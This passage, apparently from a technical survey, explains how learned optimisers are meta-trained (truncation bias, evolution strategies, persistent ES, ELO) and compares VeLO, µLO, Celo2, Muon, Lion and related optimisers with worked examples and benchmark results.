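Truncation removes the longest products from the derivative, and with them most of the explosion, but the right length for the pieces can be hard to find. Metz and colleagues tried to train a simulated four-legged robot by backpropagating through 400 steps of movement. Training with the full gradient produced nothing useful. With very short pieces, the robot learned to lunge a little way and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only when the pieces were within a narrow range of intermediate lengths.

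Training on short pieces of a run can also push a rule in the wrong direction. In their 2018 experiments, Metz and colleagues let the outer loop adjust only Adam's learning rate, on runs of 10,000 steps. They started it at 0.001, already close to the best value, but with short pieces the outer loop reduced it and the outer loss went up.

Part of the trouble is that the best rule depends on the horizon. In the example with two bowls, the best step size for the loss after one step was 0.357. After two steps the average loss is

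$$L(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1-\phi)^4 + \tfrac{3}{4}(1-3\phi)^4$$

and the best step size is 0.425. For ten steps it is 0.486, and as the run gets longer it approaches 0.5. A step size of 0.357 nearly solves the steep bowl at once but leaves 64% of the distance on the shallow one after each step. Over a long run the slower bowl accounts for almost all the remaining loss, so it pays to give up some speed on the steep bowl. After ten steps, a step size of 0.357 leaves about 38 times as much loss as 0.5 does.

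Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied a more realistic version, in which random noise shifts the bottom of the bowl at every step, much as a random batch of data would. In one dimension and without momentum, the best step size is

$$\alpha = \frac{A}{h\,(A + \sigma^2)}$$

where $h$ is the curvature, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the shifts and $A$ the expected squared distance from the true minimum. Far from the minimum this is close to $1/h$, which jumps straight to the bottom. Nearer to it the step size falls, so that the noise averages out. Choosing the best step size for the next step alone is then also best for the whole run.

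That stops being true when the curvature differs between directions and they all share one learning rate. Lowering the rate damps the jitter in the steep directions, which immediately reduces the loss, but the shallow directions then hardly move. Wu and colleagues call the resulting preference for small steps short-horizon bias. In their model it needs both noise and unequal curvature, because without noise a greedy choice of learning rate and momentum at every step is optimal. (The two bowls show a dependence on the horizon without any noise because there the step size has to stay the same throughout.)

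The bias can be very large. On a noisy quadratic function of 1,000 variables, a greedy schedule had a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. The best fixed learning rate and momentum gave 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the whole run gave 4.25. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the steep directions barely improved, and then reduced it.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network trained on MNIST. They tuned the initial learning rate and its rate of decay for horizons between 100 and 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps gave a training loss more than a thousand times as high as the one tuned for the full run, though the gap in classification errors was smaller. They tuned only two numbers, but an optimiser with thousands of weights can implicitly encode a decaying learning rate, so it is open to the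 same bias.

They also tried removing the noise from the meta-gradient by using a single batch of data for each short look-ahead. The learning rates then became far too large and training was unstable.

### Evolution strategies

To deal with the cliffs, Metz and colleagues smoothed the outer loss. They replaced its value at $\phi$ by an average over random perturbations of $\phi$:

$$L_\sigma(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\phi + \epsilon)\big]$$

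A cliff becomes a slope, and a wiggle much narrower than $\sigma$ mostly disappears. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient of this smoothed loss without any backpropagation. The method draws a random perturbation $\epsilon$, runs the optimiser once with weights $\phi + \epsilon$ and once with $\phi - \epsilon$, and compares the losses. With one such pair the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\big[L(\phi + \epsilon) - L(\phi - \epsilon)\big]$$

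and in practice one averages over many pairs. In the one-step example with two bowls, take $\phi = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, and suppose the random draw is $\epsilon = 0.1$. The losses are 0.1075 at 0.35 and 0.4075 at 0.15, so the estimate is $-1.5$, which is exactly the meta-gradient found earlier by calculus. Another draw would give a different number, but the average over draws is right.

Evolution strategies use only the values of the loss, so they have no long product of factors that could explode. They also do not have to store the intermediate results of a run, and separate computers can evaluate separate perturbations. However, their gradient estimates are noisy, because each pair of runs measures the slope in only one random direction. An optimiser with more weights therefore needs more pairs.

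Metz and colleagues therefore computed both kinds of gradient for the smoothed loss and weighted each by the inverse of its variance:

$$g = \frac{g_{\text{bp}}/\sigma^2_{\text{bp}} + g_{\text{es}}/\sigma^2_{\text{es}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{bp}} + 1/\sigma^2_{\text{es}}}$$

The subscripts stand for backpropagation and evolution strategies, and the variances are estimated separately for each weight. Early in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagated gradient was about five orders of magnitude smaller than that of the evolution strategies gradient. Later it was about twenty orders of magnitude larger, so the backpropagated gradient contributed almost nothing to the combined estimate.

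They also lengthened the pieces from 50 to 10,000 steps over 5,000 outer updates. When they removed parts of the method to test their effect, either gradient alone was less stable and gave worse optimisers than the two combined. Pieces fixed at 10 or 100 steps gave poor results, and results with pieces of 1,000 steps varied widely between attempts.

### Persistent evolution strategies

The outer loop can update the learned optimiser only once after each piece of a training run, so long pieces require a lot of computation per update. Evolution strategies also work on short pieces, but if every piece starts from the same state with a new perturbation, they have the same bias as truncated backpropagation.

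Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed the bias with two small changes. Each perturbed copy of the run carries its own state on to the next piece, and the method keeps a running total of the perturbations applied to that copy. For a run of $K$ pieces and $N$ copies the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{K} \xi_t^{(i)} L_t^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_t^{(i)} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \epsilon_\tau^{(i)}$$

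where $L_t^{(i)}$ is the loss of copy $i$ summed over piece $t$, and $\epsilon_\tau^{(i)}$ is the perturbation it received in piece $\tau$.

The total is needed because the loss in piece $t$ depends on the meta-parameters used in every piece up to $t$. If each piece has its own copy of the meta-parameters, $\phi_1, \phi_2$ and so on, all with the same value, then the derivative of the loss with respect to $\phi$ is the sum of its derivatives with respect to $\phi_1$ up to $\phi_t$. Evolution strategies estimate the derivative with respect to $\phi_\tau$ by multiplying the loss by $\epsilon_\tau$ and dividing by $\sigma^2$. Adding these estimates for every $\tau$ up to $t$ gives the loss times the total $\xi_t$, divided by $\sigma^2$. Truncated evolution strategies multiply the loss by $\epsilon_t$ alone, so they leave out the effect of all earlier pieces.

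For the steep bowl with $a = 3$ and pieces of one step each, $\theta_2 = (1 - 3\phi_1)(1 - 3\phi_2)$, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the copies of $\phi$ used in the first and second steps. At $\phi = 0.25$, the derivative with respect to each copy is $-0.75$, and their sum is the true derivative, $-1.5$. Truncation includes only the derivative with respect to $\phi_2$, so it gives half the true value.

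Vicol and colleagues tested the method on the schedule problem that Wu and colleagues used, cutting runs of 5,000 steps into pieces of 10 or 100. Truncated evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule, while the persistent version found the right one. Vicol and colleagues also trained a learned optimiser on runs of 1,000 steps cut into pieces of four. The persistent version reached lower losses, and its results depended less on the optimiser's initial weights.

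The estimate is unbiased for the smoothed loss, and for the original loss if that is quadratic. This assumes that $\phi$ stays fixed throughout the run, but the point of using short pieces is to update $\phi$ between them. The optimisee's state then reflects older versions of the rule. Vicol and colleagues call this hysteresis and recommend small outer learning rates to limit it. The noise can also grow with the number of pieces, because the running total of perturbations also grows. In their measurements on a small language model, the variance first fell as they cut the run into more pieces, then rose in proportion to the number of pieces. Using backpropagation for the most recent piece reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100.

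### Which loss, and how long a run?

Researchers who use persistent evolution strategies usually choose the average training loss as the outer objective. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) applied the method to runs of 2,000 steps, split into pieces of 20 steps.

Training on the average loss still favours early progress. In the two-bowl example, the best step size for the average loss over two steps is 0.374, which is much closer to the best value for one step, 0.357, than to the best value for the final loss, 0.425. Splitting the run into one-step pieces without correcting for truncation would give 0.366.

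In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained on the final loss instead of the average loss. They used evolution strategies on complete runs, which took an enormous amount of compute, and reported that this gave lower losses than training on the average. With the resulting optimiser, the loss sometimes stays flat or even rises for part of a run, because the outer objective doesn't penalise this. Stopping such a run early could give a much worse model than Adam would have.

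A learned optimiser can in principle be trained on the final loss without completing a run before each update. Vicol and colleagues point out that the final loss equals the initial loss plus the change at each step, and these changes can be added up piece by piece. Training on the average loss can still give a good final result. Moudgil and colleagues trained their rule that way, with persistent evolution strategies, and on a run of 50,000 steps it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. This comparison is weak evidence about the objective, because the two optimisers differ in many other respects, including a step size that the user tunes for Moudgil's rule but not for VeLO.

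The outer loop also needs a way to choose the length of each run. Many researchers draw it from a log-uniform distribution:

$$p(N) = \frac{1}{N \log(N_{\max}/N_{\min})}$$

Under this distribution, a length between 100 and 200 is as likely as one between 1,000 and 2,000. *Celo* (2025) used it with limits of 100 and 2,000, so the median run lasts about 450 steps and fewer than a quarter of runs go past step 1,000. *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023) used a range of 100 to 1,000 and explains that it chose this distribution to emphasise early steps.

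A curriculum instead starts with short runs and lengthens them at regular intervals up to some maximum. VeLO's training used one and also increased the size of the optimisees. Lengthening the runs faster gives the optimiser more training on late steps, but if long runs come too soon, the optimiser is still so poor that they diverge and the meta-gradients are mostly noise.

### Resuming from earlier runs

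Both schemes start every run from a freshly initialised network. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that this wastes computation. To train on step 5,000, the outer loop must first run the 4,999 steps before it, even if the optimiser already handles them well. Their method, ELO, stores a state from an earlier run and continues from there.

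After each run, ELO finds the step with the lowest loss. The run stalled or began to diverge after that step, so the optimiser needs more training from there. ELO saves the complete state at that step, including the running totals of perturbations. The next run resumes from it with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh. A resumed run can also save a state for the next one, so runs of at most 2,000 steps can form a much longer chain. When Huang and colleagues set the probability to 0.9, the latest step reached was 91,221, compared with 5,153 at a probability of 0.1.

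Resuming a run from a stored state provably leaves the persistent estimate unbiased for quadratic losses. The hysteresis remains, however, and a chain of resumed runs can span many changes to the optimiser. Only one state is stored at a time, to keep it from becoming too outdated.

On its own, the buffer exposes a poor optimiser to difficult late steps from the beginning. ELO therefore adds an expert, a reliable hand-designed optimiser. At each inner step the expert and the learned optimiser both propose an update from the same point, and the optimisee moves to a weighted average of the two results:

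$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-\alpha)\,(\theta_n - \Delta^{E}_n) + \alpha\,(\theta_n - \Delta^{O}_n)$$

Here $\Delta^E_n$ is the expert's update and $\Delta^O_n$ the learned optimiser's. The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over meta-training. At the start the expert makes all the moves, so the loss on the task contains no information about the learned optimiser, and ELO trains it to imitate the expert instead. One loss measures the error in direction and another the error in length:

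$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{dir}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta^E \cdot \Delta^O}{\|\Delta^E\|\,\|\Delta^O\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{mag}} = \big|\,\|\Delta^E\| - \|\Delta^O\|\,\big|$$

The imitation loss is 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second. The full outer objective weights the imitation loss by $1 - \alpha$ and the task loss by $\alpha$. By the end $\alpha$ is 1, so only task performance counts and the learned optimiser can depart from the expert.

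Suppose the expert's update is $(0.1, 0)$. An update of $(0.2, 0)$ points in the same direction but is twice as long, and its imitation loss is 0.03. An update of $(0, 0.1)$ has the right length but is perpendicular to the expert's, and its imitation loss is 0.7. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.02, so ordinary regression would penalise them fairly similarly.

Huang and colleagues applied ELO to a small fully connected optimiser and to the rule of Moudgil and colleagues. Meta-training used networks with one hidden layer of 32 units and images of 8 by 8 pixels. They then removed parts of the method and compared the resulting optimisers on a language model with 30 million parameters:

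| Version of the small optimiser's training | Result |
|---|---|
| Buffer without expert | Unstable meta-training, large and noisy meta-gradients, poor optimiser |
| Expert without buffer | Stable meta-training, much better optimiser |
| Both | Stable meta-training, best optimiser, with a lead that grew late in the run |

So most of the stability came from the expert, and the buffer helped only once the expert was added. Separate losses for direction and length also worked better than ordinary regression. The best expert depended on the optimiser being trained. It was Adam for the small network, which treats each parameter separately, and Muon for the rule of Moudgil and colleagues. Muon is a hand-designed optimiser that, like their rule, processes each weight matrix as a whole.

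Huang and colleagues compared ELO with the older ways of choosing run lengths by using each version of the small optimiser to train a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The transformer reached 32% accuracy when the optimiser had been trained with log-uniform run lengths, 68% with a curriculum combined with imitation, and 75% with ELO. A tuned version of Adam reached 74%. The rule of Moudgil and colleagues, which already worked on long runs, gained much less from ELO, going from 75.9% to 76.4%. ELO made each outer step 36% slower for the small optimiser and 24% slower for the other.

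The horizon problem also affected the choice of how often to resume. In an evaluation on image-classification runs of 10,000 steps, a 0.1 probability of resuming gave the lowest loss. Higher probabilities did better on a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for about 19,000 steps, so Huang and colleagues chose 0.8. The tasks differ as well as the run lengths, so the horizon may not be the whole explanation. Because Huang and colleagues used this language model to choose the probability, it is not a fully independent test of their method.

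## How well do learned optimisers work, and what have they learned to do?

An optimiser that can handle long runs is still of little use if it works only on networks like those in its meta-training. In 2022 Metz and colleagues tried to solve this by meta-training their optimiser, VeLO, on a huge variety of tasks. Later groups meta-trained on a few tiny tasks and designed more of the update rule by hand. Some of their optimisers took only a few hours to meta-train on a single chip, and the best of them train large language models better than VeLO does.

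### VeLO

VeLO gives each weight tensor (an array of parameters, such as the weight matrix of one layer) of the optimisee an LSTM with 512 units. The inputs to this LSTM include the training loss, the fraction of the run completed and averages of the tensor's gradients. The LSTM outputs the weights of a much smaller network, with two hidden layers of four units each, which computes the step for every parameter in the tensor. A tensor may have millions of parameters but needs only one LSTM, so the LSTM can be fairly large without slowing training much. The LSTMs also share a summary signal, which lets VeLO coordinate its treatment of different layers.

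Metz and colleagues generated the training tasks at random by sampling a type of model, a dataset, a loss function and details such as width and depth. The models ranged from small fully connected networks to transformers, and some were themselves learned optimisers. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs (Google's chips for machine learning), or about 4,000 TPU-months in total. Moudgil and colleagues estimated that this was roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

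Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks with small models, each of which one chip could train in under an hour. With no tuning, VeLO reached a lower loss on every task than Adam did with the best of 15 learning rates. Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to match VeLO on about half the tasks, and more than sixteen times as many on 14% of them. NAdamW, a variant of Adam, was a stronger baseline because Metz and colleagues chose its learning-rate schedule and other settings from 1,000 trials per task. A single run of VeLO still beat it on more than 85% of the tasks. However, the 83 tasks resembled those used in meta-training. VeLO also matched or beat a tuned Adam on five of six larger standard workloads.

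VeLO started to fall behind at around 500 million parameters. Very few of its meta-training tasks had involved models with even 25 million. On a vision transformer with 650 million parameters, it did worse than an Adam baseline that researchers had tuned by hand for more than a year. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, training was unstable, and VeLO did worse step for step than an untuned Adafactor (a relative of Adam that uses less memory), even though VeLO used batches four times as large. VeLO also got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. It did poorly at reinforcement learning too, which its meta-training had not included. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with VeLO but earned much less reward than with Adam at its default settings, and it learned only to stand still when evolution strategies supplied the gradients.

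VeLO is also not quite free of settings, because the user has to specify the total number of steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out. VeLO uses this number to time a steep drop in the loss just before the end, so a finished run is hard to extend. Metz and colleagues tried several ways of extending runs on 620 tasks, and simply continuing was the worst in 52% of cases.

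### Making it cheaper

Learned optimisers have trouble on large models partly because of the models' width. A unit in a hidden layer adds up $n$ inputs, where $n$ is the width of the layer before it. Suppose each input has size 1 and one training step changes every weight by 0.001, always in the direction that increases the sum. The sum then changes by 0.128 in a network of width 128 and by 8.192 in one of width 8,192. An optimiser that learned good step sizes on the narrow network will take steps far too large to train the wide one.

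Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *µLO*, corrected for this by adapting the maximal update parametrisation, a set of scaling rules that other researchers had worked out for Adam and gradient descent. For a hidden layer, their version of a small learned optimiser makes the update

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \frac{1}{n}\,\lambda_1\, d\; e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where the network outputs $d$ and $m$ for the direction and size of the step, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both fixed at 0.001. The division by $n$ keeps the change in each unit's sum about the same at any width. The optimisee also needs a particular random initialisation and a scaling factor on its output layer.

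Thérien and colleagues meta-trained their optimisers only on fully connected image classifiers, with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024 and runs of 1,000 steps. They then tested them on 35 tasks, including vision transformers and language models. The scaled optimisers worked much better on wide networks than unscaled optimisers of the same design with the same compute. They also worked on networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long as those in meta-training, which the theory doesn't predict. Thérien and colleagues compared them with AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step). They tuned AdamW over more than 500 settings per task, but only at width 1,024, so the chosen settings may not have been the best for wider networks.

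In *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the compute needed for meta-training. Their optimiser, Celo, took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train. Like VeLO, it learned a step-size schedule along with the update rule. The researchers later attributed Celo's failure on large tasks to the learned schedule. In its successor, Celo2, the user sets the step size.

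### Muon and Celo2

Celo2 borrows its most distinctive step from Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The name, as NVIDIA explains, stands for "MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz". Muon keeps an ordinary momentum average for each weight matrix, and this average is itself a matrix, $M$. Any matrix can be factored as

$$M = U S V^{\top}$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which give the strength of $M$ along each pair of directions. Usually a few are much larger than the rest, so an ordinary momentum step mostly moves the weights along a few directions. Muon uses approximately $UV^{\top}$ instead, which has the same directions at equal strength. Rare directions thus get as much movement as common ones.

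Computing the factors exactly would be slow. The Newton–Schulz method first divides $M$ by its overall size to get $X$, and then repeats the following update five times:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^{\top})X + c\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

With $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, each round turns a singular value $s$ into $as + bs^3 + cs^5$ without changing the directions. If $M$ has singular values of 3 and 0.3, they are 0.995 and 0.0995 after the division. They become 0.70 and 0.34 after one round, and 0.70 and 0.71 after five, so the tenfold difference has almost disappeared. The rounds rely on matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

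At each training step, Celo2 does the following for a weight matrix:

1. Collect a set of features for every parameter. These include its gradient, its present value, three momentum averages with different memories, a running average of the squared gradient, and similar averages over its row and column of the matrix.
2. Rescale each feature by its typical size across the matrix.
3. Feed the features into a network with two hidden layers of eight units, which outputs one number per parameter. The same network serves every parameter.
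4. Orthogonalise the resulting matrix with Newton–Schulz, as Muon does with its momentum.
5. Divide the result by its root-mean-square size, so that a typical entry is about 1.
6. Multiply by the user's step size and subtract from the weights, along with any weight decay.

With $D_t$ for the network's output, $O$ for orthogonalisation, $\eta_t$ for the step size and $\lambda$ for the weight decay, the update is

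$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\frac{O(D_t)}{\|O(D_t)\|_{\text{rms}}} - \eta_t\lambda\,\theta_t$$

The network therefore affects only the direction of the step, not how far the weights move on average. Adam updates the embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and parameters that do not form a matrix, such as biases.

Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks using 8 by 8 pixel images. To find out which design choices mattered, Moudgil and colleagues used simpler versions of Celo2, without orthogonalisation, to train a language model with 30 million parameters. The validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) was 3.81 with the normalised output and 3.96 without it. Randomly rescaling the optimisee's parameters during meta-training, much as Lv and colleagues did in 2017, made a bigger difference, since the loss was 4.42 without it. A larger network,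 with 32 units per layer instead of eight, didn't help, and gave a loss of 3.87.

### The comparisons of 2026

Moudgil and colleagues found that Celo2 outperformed both AdamW and VeLO on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of the tasks Celo2 was meta-trained on. On three Atari games, they found that Celo2 did about as well as a tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

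AdamW is no longer the strongest baseline, however, and Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon only at 124 million parameters. In their closest comparison, Celo2 was identical to Muon except that it orthogonalised the learned network's output instead of the momentum. That version finished with a validation loss of 3.35588, compared with 3.35636 for Muon and 3.36785 for the default version of Celo2. So at this size the learned network did about as well as a plain momentum average, and much of Celo2's lead over AdamW probably comes from the part that people designed. A version without orthogonalisation, in which the learned network updated every parameter, was also stable on this model but did worse. Celo2's richer features also take more memory, since it stores about four running averages per parameter, while Adam stores two and Muon one.

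Huang and colleagues then retrained Celo2 with ELO, their method for long runs, having it imitate an expert, Muon, at first. The resulting ELO-Celo2 beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, it lost to Muon but still did better than AdamW and much better than the original Celo2. On ImageNet, its lead over AdamW was about 2.4 percentage points for the vision transformer but only 0.3 for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The learned optimisers needed stronger data augmentation (random distortions of the training images) to avoid overfitting, and Huang and colleagues tuned its strength separately for each method.

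The reversal at 1.3 billion parameters is a single comparison, and they chose every method's weight decay on the 124-million model, so a different choice might have changed the gap. But they themselves conclude that their learned optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suspect that four tiny meta-training tasks are too few, and suggest adding scaling rules like those in µLO.

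In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung at KAIST, a South Korean university, reported a very different ranking in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. Their optimiser stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time. The most recent gradient has a slot of its own, the next slot covers up to two steps, the next up to four, and so on. For each group of at most 256 parameters, a network with about 37,000 weights looks at all the slots and assigns each one a coefficient:

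$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

Here $S_h$ is the average gradient in slot $h$ and $\alpha_h$ is its coefficient. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on networks with fewer than 9,000 parameters. In Choi and colleagues' tests on 12 tasks, their optimiser performed 5.3% better than Adam on average, VeLO performed 4.5% better, and Celo2 performed 6.0% worse.

| Comparison | Models | Step sizes tried | Outcome |
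|---|---|---|---|
| Moudgil and colleagues | Language model, 124 million parameters | 7 for Celo2, 10 for Muon | Practically a tie |
| Moudgil and colleagues | Language model, 1.3 billion | 7 for Celo2; for AdamW, values from larger earlier searches | Celo2 ahead of AdamW and VeLO |
| Huang and colleagues | Language models, 30 million and 124 million | 7 for each method | ELO-Celo2 ahead of Muon and AdamW |
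| Huang and colleagues | Language model, 1.3 billion | 7 for each method | Muon ahead of ELO-Celo2 |
| Choi and colleagues | 12 tasks, 32,000 to 7 million parameters | 1 for Adam; 1 preset value per task for Celo2 | KAIST optimiser 5.3% above Adam, Celo2 6.0% below |

### Why Celo2 can win one comparison and lose another

Nine of the 12 tasks involved training small graph networks to classify the nodes of a citation network. The other three involved training two small language models and a vision transformer. On the graph networks, Celo2 was slightly better than Adam, with an average accuracy of 74.5% against 73.8%. Nearly all of Celo2's overall deficit comes from two tasks. On BERT-Tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters that learns to fill in missing words, Celo2's loss was 5.16 against Adam's 3.78. On the vision transformer, Celo2's accuracy was 15.9% against Adam's 25.4%.

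Choi and colleagues did not tune Celo2's step size. For the language models they used the value that Moudgil and colleagues had published for a model with 30 million parameters, and for the vision transformer they used a constant 0.001. Moudgil and colleagues had found that 0.000046, decayed to zero, worked best for a larger vision transformer, and 0.001 was the highest value they tried in any experiment. A step size more than twenty times too large could easily explain the poor accuracy, though nobody has rerun the task to check. Celo2 leaves the step size to the user by design, so running it with a preset value does not test it as it was meant to be used.

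This doesn't make the KAIST comparison unfair, because many people want an optimiser they don't have to tune, and on small tasks the KAIST optimiser and VeLO both provide that. But the 5.3% lead depends on the baseline, which was Adam with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and no schedule. Choi and colleagues also tuned several hand-designed optimisers for each task, again without schedules, and these came out between 2.2% and 3.7% above the fixed Adam. The KAIST optimiser's lead over the best of them, gradient descent with momentum, is about 1.5%. On the vision transformer, tuned Adam and AdamW both beat the KAIST optimiser.

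Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, BERT-Base, with 110 million parameters. Their optimiser and Adam both ended at a loss of 7.410. BERT-Tiny reached 3.78 with the same Adam settings on the same kind of text, and a model 25 times as large should do much better than that, so something had gone wrong in both BERT-Base runs. They may have stalled at the same plateau, for example by learning how common each word is and ignoring the context, in which case any two optimisers that got that far would tie. The training text was also limited to 50 million tokens, which each run went through dozens of times. Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer in both runs, so the learned optimiser trained only 85 million of the parameters. The experiment shows that the KAIST optimiser stays stable on a model of this size, but it shows very little about how well the optimiser trains one.

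### What the rules compute

Even a small optimiser network is hard to understand from its weights. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues worked out much of how four of them worked. Each was a recurrent network that received only the gradient of a parameter and returned a step. They trained one on random linear regression problems and one on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a long curved valley. The other two learned to train small classifiers, one for a toy dataset and one for handwritten digits. All four reached a lower average loss over a run than momentum, RMSprop and Adam, even though the researchers had tuned each of those three by choosing from 2,500 random settings.

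Their main tool was a plot of the optimiser's step against the incoming gradient, with the optimiser's memory frozen at some moment so that the step depends only on that gradient. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and RMSprop changes its slope. A learned optimiser can be plotted the same way, however complicated its memory is.

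They also looked for fixed points, states of the memory that stay put as long as the gradient doesn't change. With the gradient held at zero, the memory generally settled into such a state. Near it, the network behaves almost linearly, and its memory splits into separate components that each follow

$$v_j \leftarrow \beta_j v_j + \alpha_j g$$

apart from a constant. This is the formula for momentum. In the Rosenbrock optimiser a single component did nearly all the work. In some optimisers the learned $\beta$ exactly matched the best value that tuning had found for ordinary momentum, and those optimisers performed no better than momentum did.

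So the gains had to come from elsewhere. The plots flattened for large gradients, which means that a gradient far above the usual range produced a step hardly larger than a moderate one did. Engineers deliberately use the same technique, called gradient clipping. The Rosenbrock optimiser relied on it a good deal, while the linear regression optimiser mostly stayed on the straight part of its curve, where clipping has no effect.

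Two of the optimisers, for linear regression and for digits, had also learned a schedule, timed by a drift in their memory. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed them only zeros, the memory still moved from its initial state towards the fixed point, and the slope of the plot changed along the way.

The optimisers also lowered their learning rate after a series of large gradients, whereas clipping limits the response to the current gradient only. To find the mechanism, Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the gradient constant at several nonzero values. Each value had its own fixed point, and the points lay along an S-shaped curve in the optimiser's memory. Persistent large gradients move the memory towards one end of the curve, where the update grows less steeply with the gradient. This mechanism is new, although RMSprop and Adam achieve a similar effect by dividing by a running average.

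The digit optimiser also used lower learning rates for biases than for weights, and higher ones in later layers. It had no input that identified the layer, so it may have distinguished layers by the size of their gradients. Maheswaranathan and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and that the optimiser could be responding to something else that varies between layers. They also did not work out how the mechanisms combine, so they could not replace any of the learned optimisers with a formula.

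Studies of larger optimisers have mostly looked at behaviour. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO increases its step sizes at the start of a run and shrinks them towards the end, as people often do by hand, although nobody had built such a schedule into it. Its step sizes differed by up to six orders of magnitude between tensors of the same model, which none of the hand-designed optimisers they examined did. Choi and colleagues intervened on their optimiser. When they replaced its learned coefficients with equal ones partway through training a small image classifier, the accumulated training loss rose by about 17%, even though they kept the learned overall scale. On the vision transformer, with the scale fixed at 1, all three runs with the learned coefficients finished and all three with equal coefficients diverged. How the optimiser weights past gradients therefore matters, at least for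 these models.

### Searching for a formula instead

If a learned optimiser mostly rediscovers known tricks, one could search for a short formula directly. Xiangning Chen and colleagues did this in 2023. They searched over programs for update rules and simplified the result into an optimiser called Lion. Leaving out weight decay, it reads

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

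where $g_t$ is the gradient and $m_t$ a running average of it. Every parameter moves by exactly $\alpha$ at every step, and the average only determines which way. Lion stores one number per parameter, half as many as Adam. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, notes that a formula like this is much easier to analyse and implement than a learned network. It also raises the familiar worry about whether a rule that a search found on small tasks will work at full scale.

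More recent searches have found similar or partly familiar rules. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) encoded optimisers as "genomes" and bred the ones that trained models best. The winner also used the sign of the gradient, dropped Adam's correction for its early averages, and beat Adam on image tasks. Lion was already known by then, so this result supports sign-based rules less strongly than a fully independent discovery would.

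Language models now run such searches too. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to propose hypotheses, a second to turn them into candidate optimisers, a third to test them and a fourth to review the results. The candidates are short programs in a restricted language with building blocks such as momentum, signs and orthogonalisation, and a compiler rejects invalid ones before any training. The search produced RS-MR, which combines orthogonalised steps like Muon's with normalised rows and a soft gate that weakens the update in some blocks of the matrix. RS-MR outperformed Muon on Li and colleagues' own benchmark, though AdamW still handled the embeddings and other parameters that are not hidden weight matrices. It was not the best candidate in the search's short trials. Li and colleagues picked it after longer runs, because short ones can favour brittle rules. Wu and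 colleagues found much the same problem in learned schedules.

A search can also fail to improve on its starting point. *CliffSearch* (2026) gave agents Muon, Adam and AdamW and had them evolve new optimisers for a fixed transformer over three generations of eight candidates. In one version of the workflow, the original Adam was still the best at the end. With so few candidates, this result is only weak evidence about how many better rules exist.

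### Use in practice

No developer appears to have reported using a learned network as the optimiser for a large production training run. The evidence is limited because the leading companies publish few details of how they train their models. The optimisers that developers do disclose are hand-designed. For example, NVIDIA names Kimi K2 and GLM-5 as models trained with Muon. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues still described hand-designed optimisers as the dominant choice.

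Part of the reason is that VeLO was written for JAX, a programming framework that most practitioners don't use. Janson, Thérien and colleagues argue that this has kept learned optimisers largely out of reach, so they built PyLO, a library that makes them available in the more popular PyTorch. But even with better software, a developer planning a much larger run has little reason yet to switch, because Muon did better than the best learned optimiser in the largest direct comparison so far, at 1.3 billion parameters.

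## What does RL² learn, and where is the learning stored?

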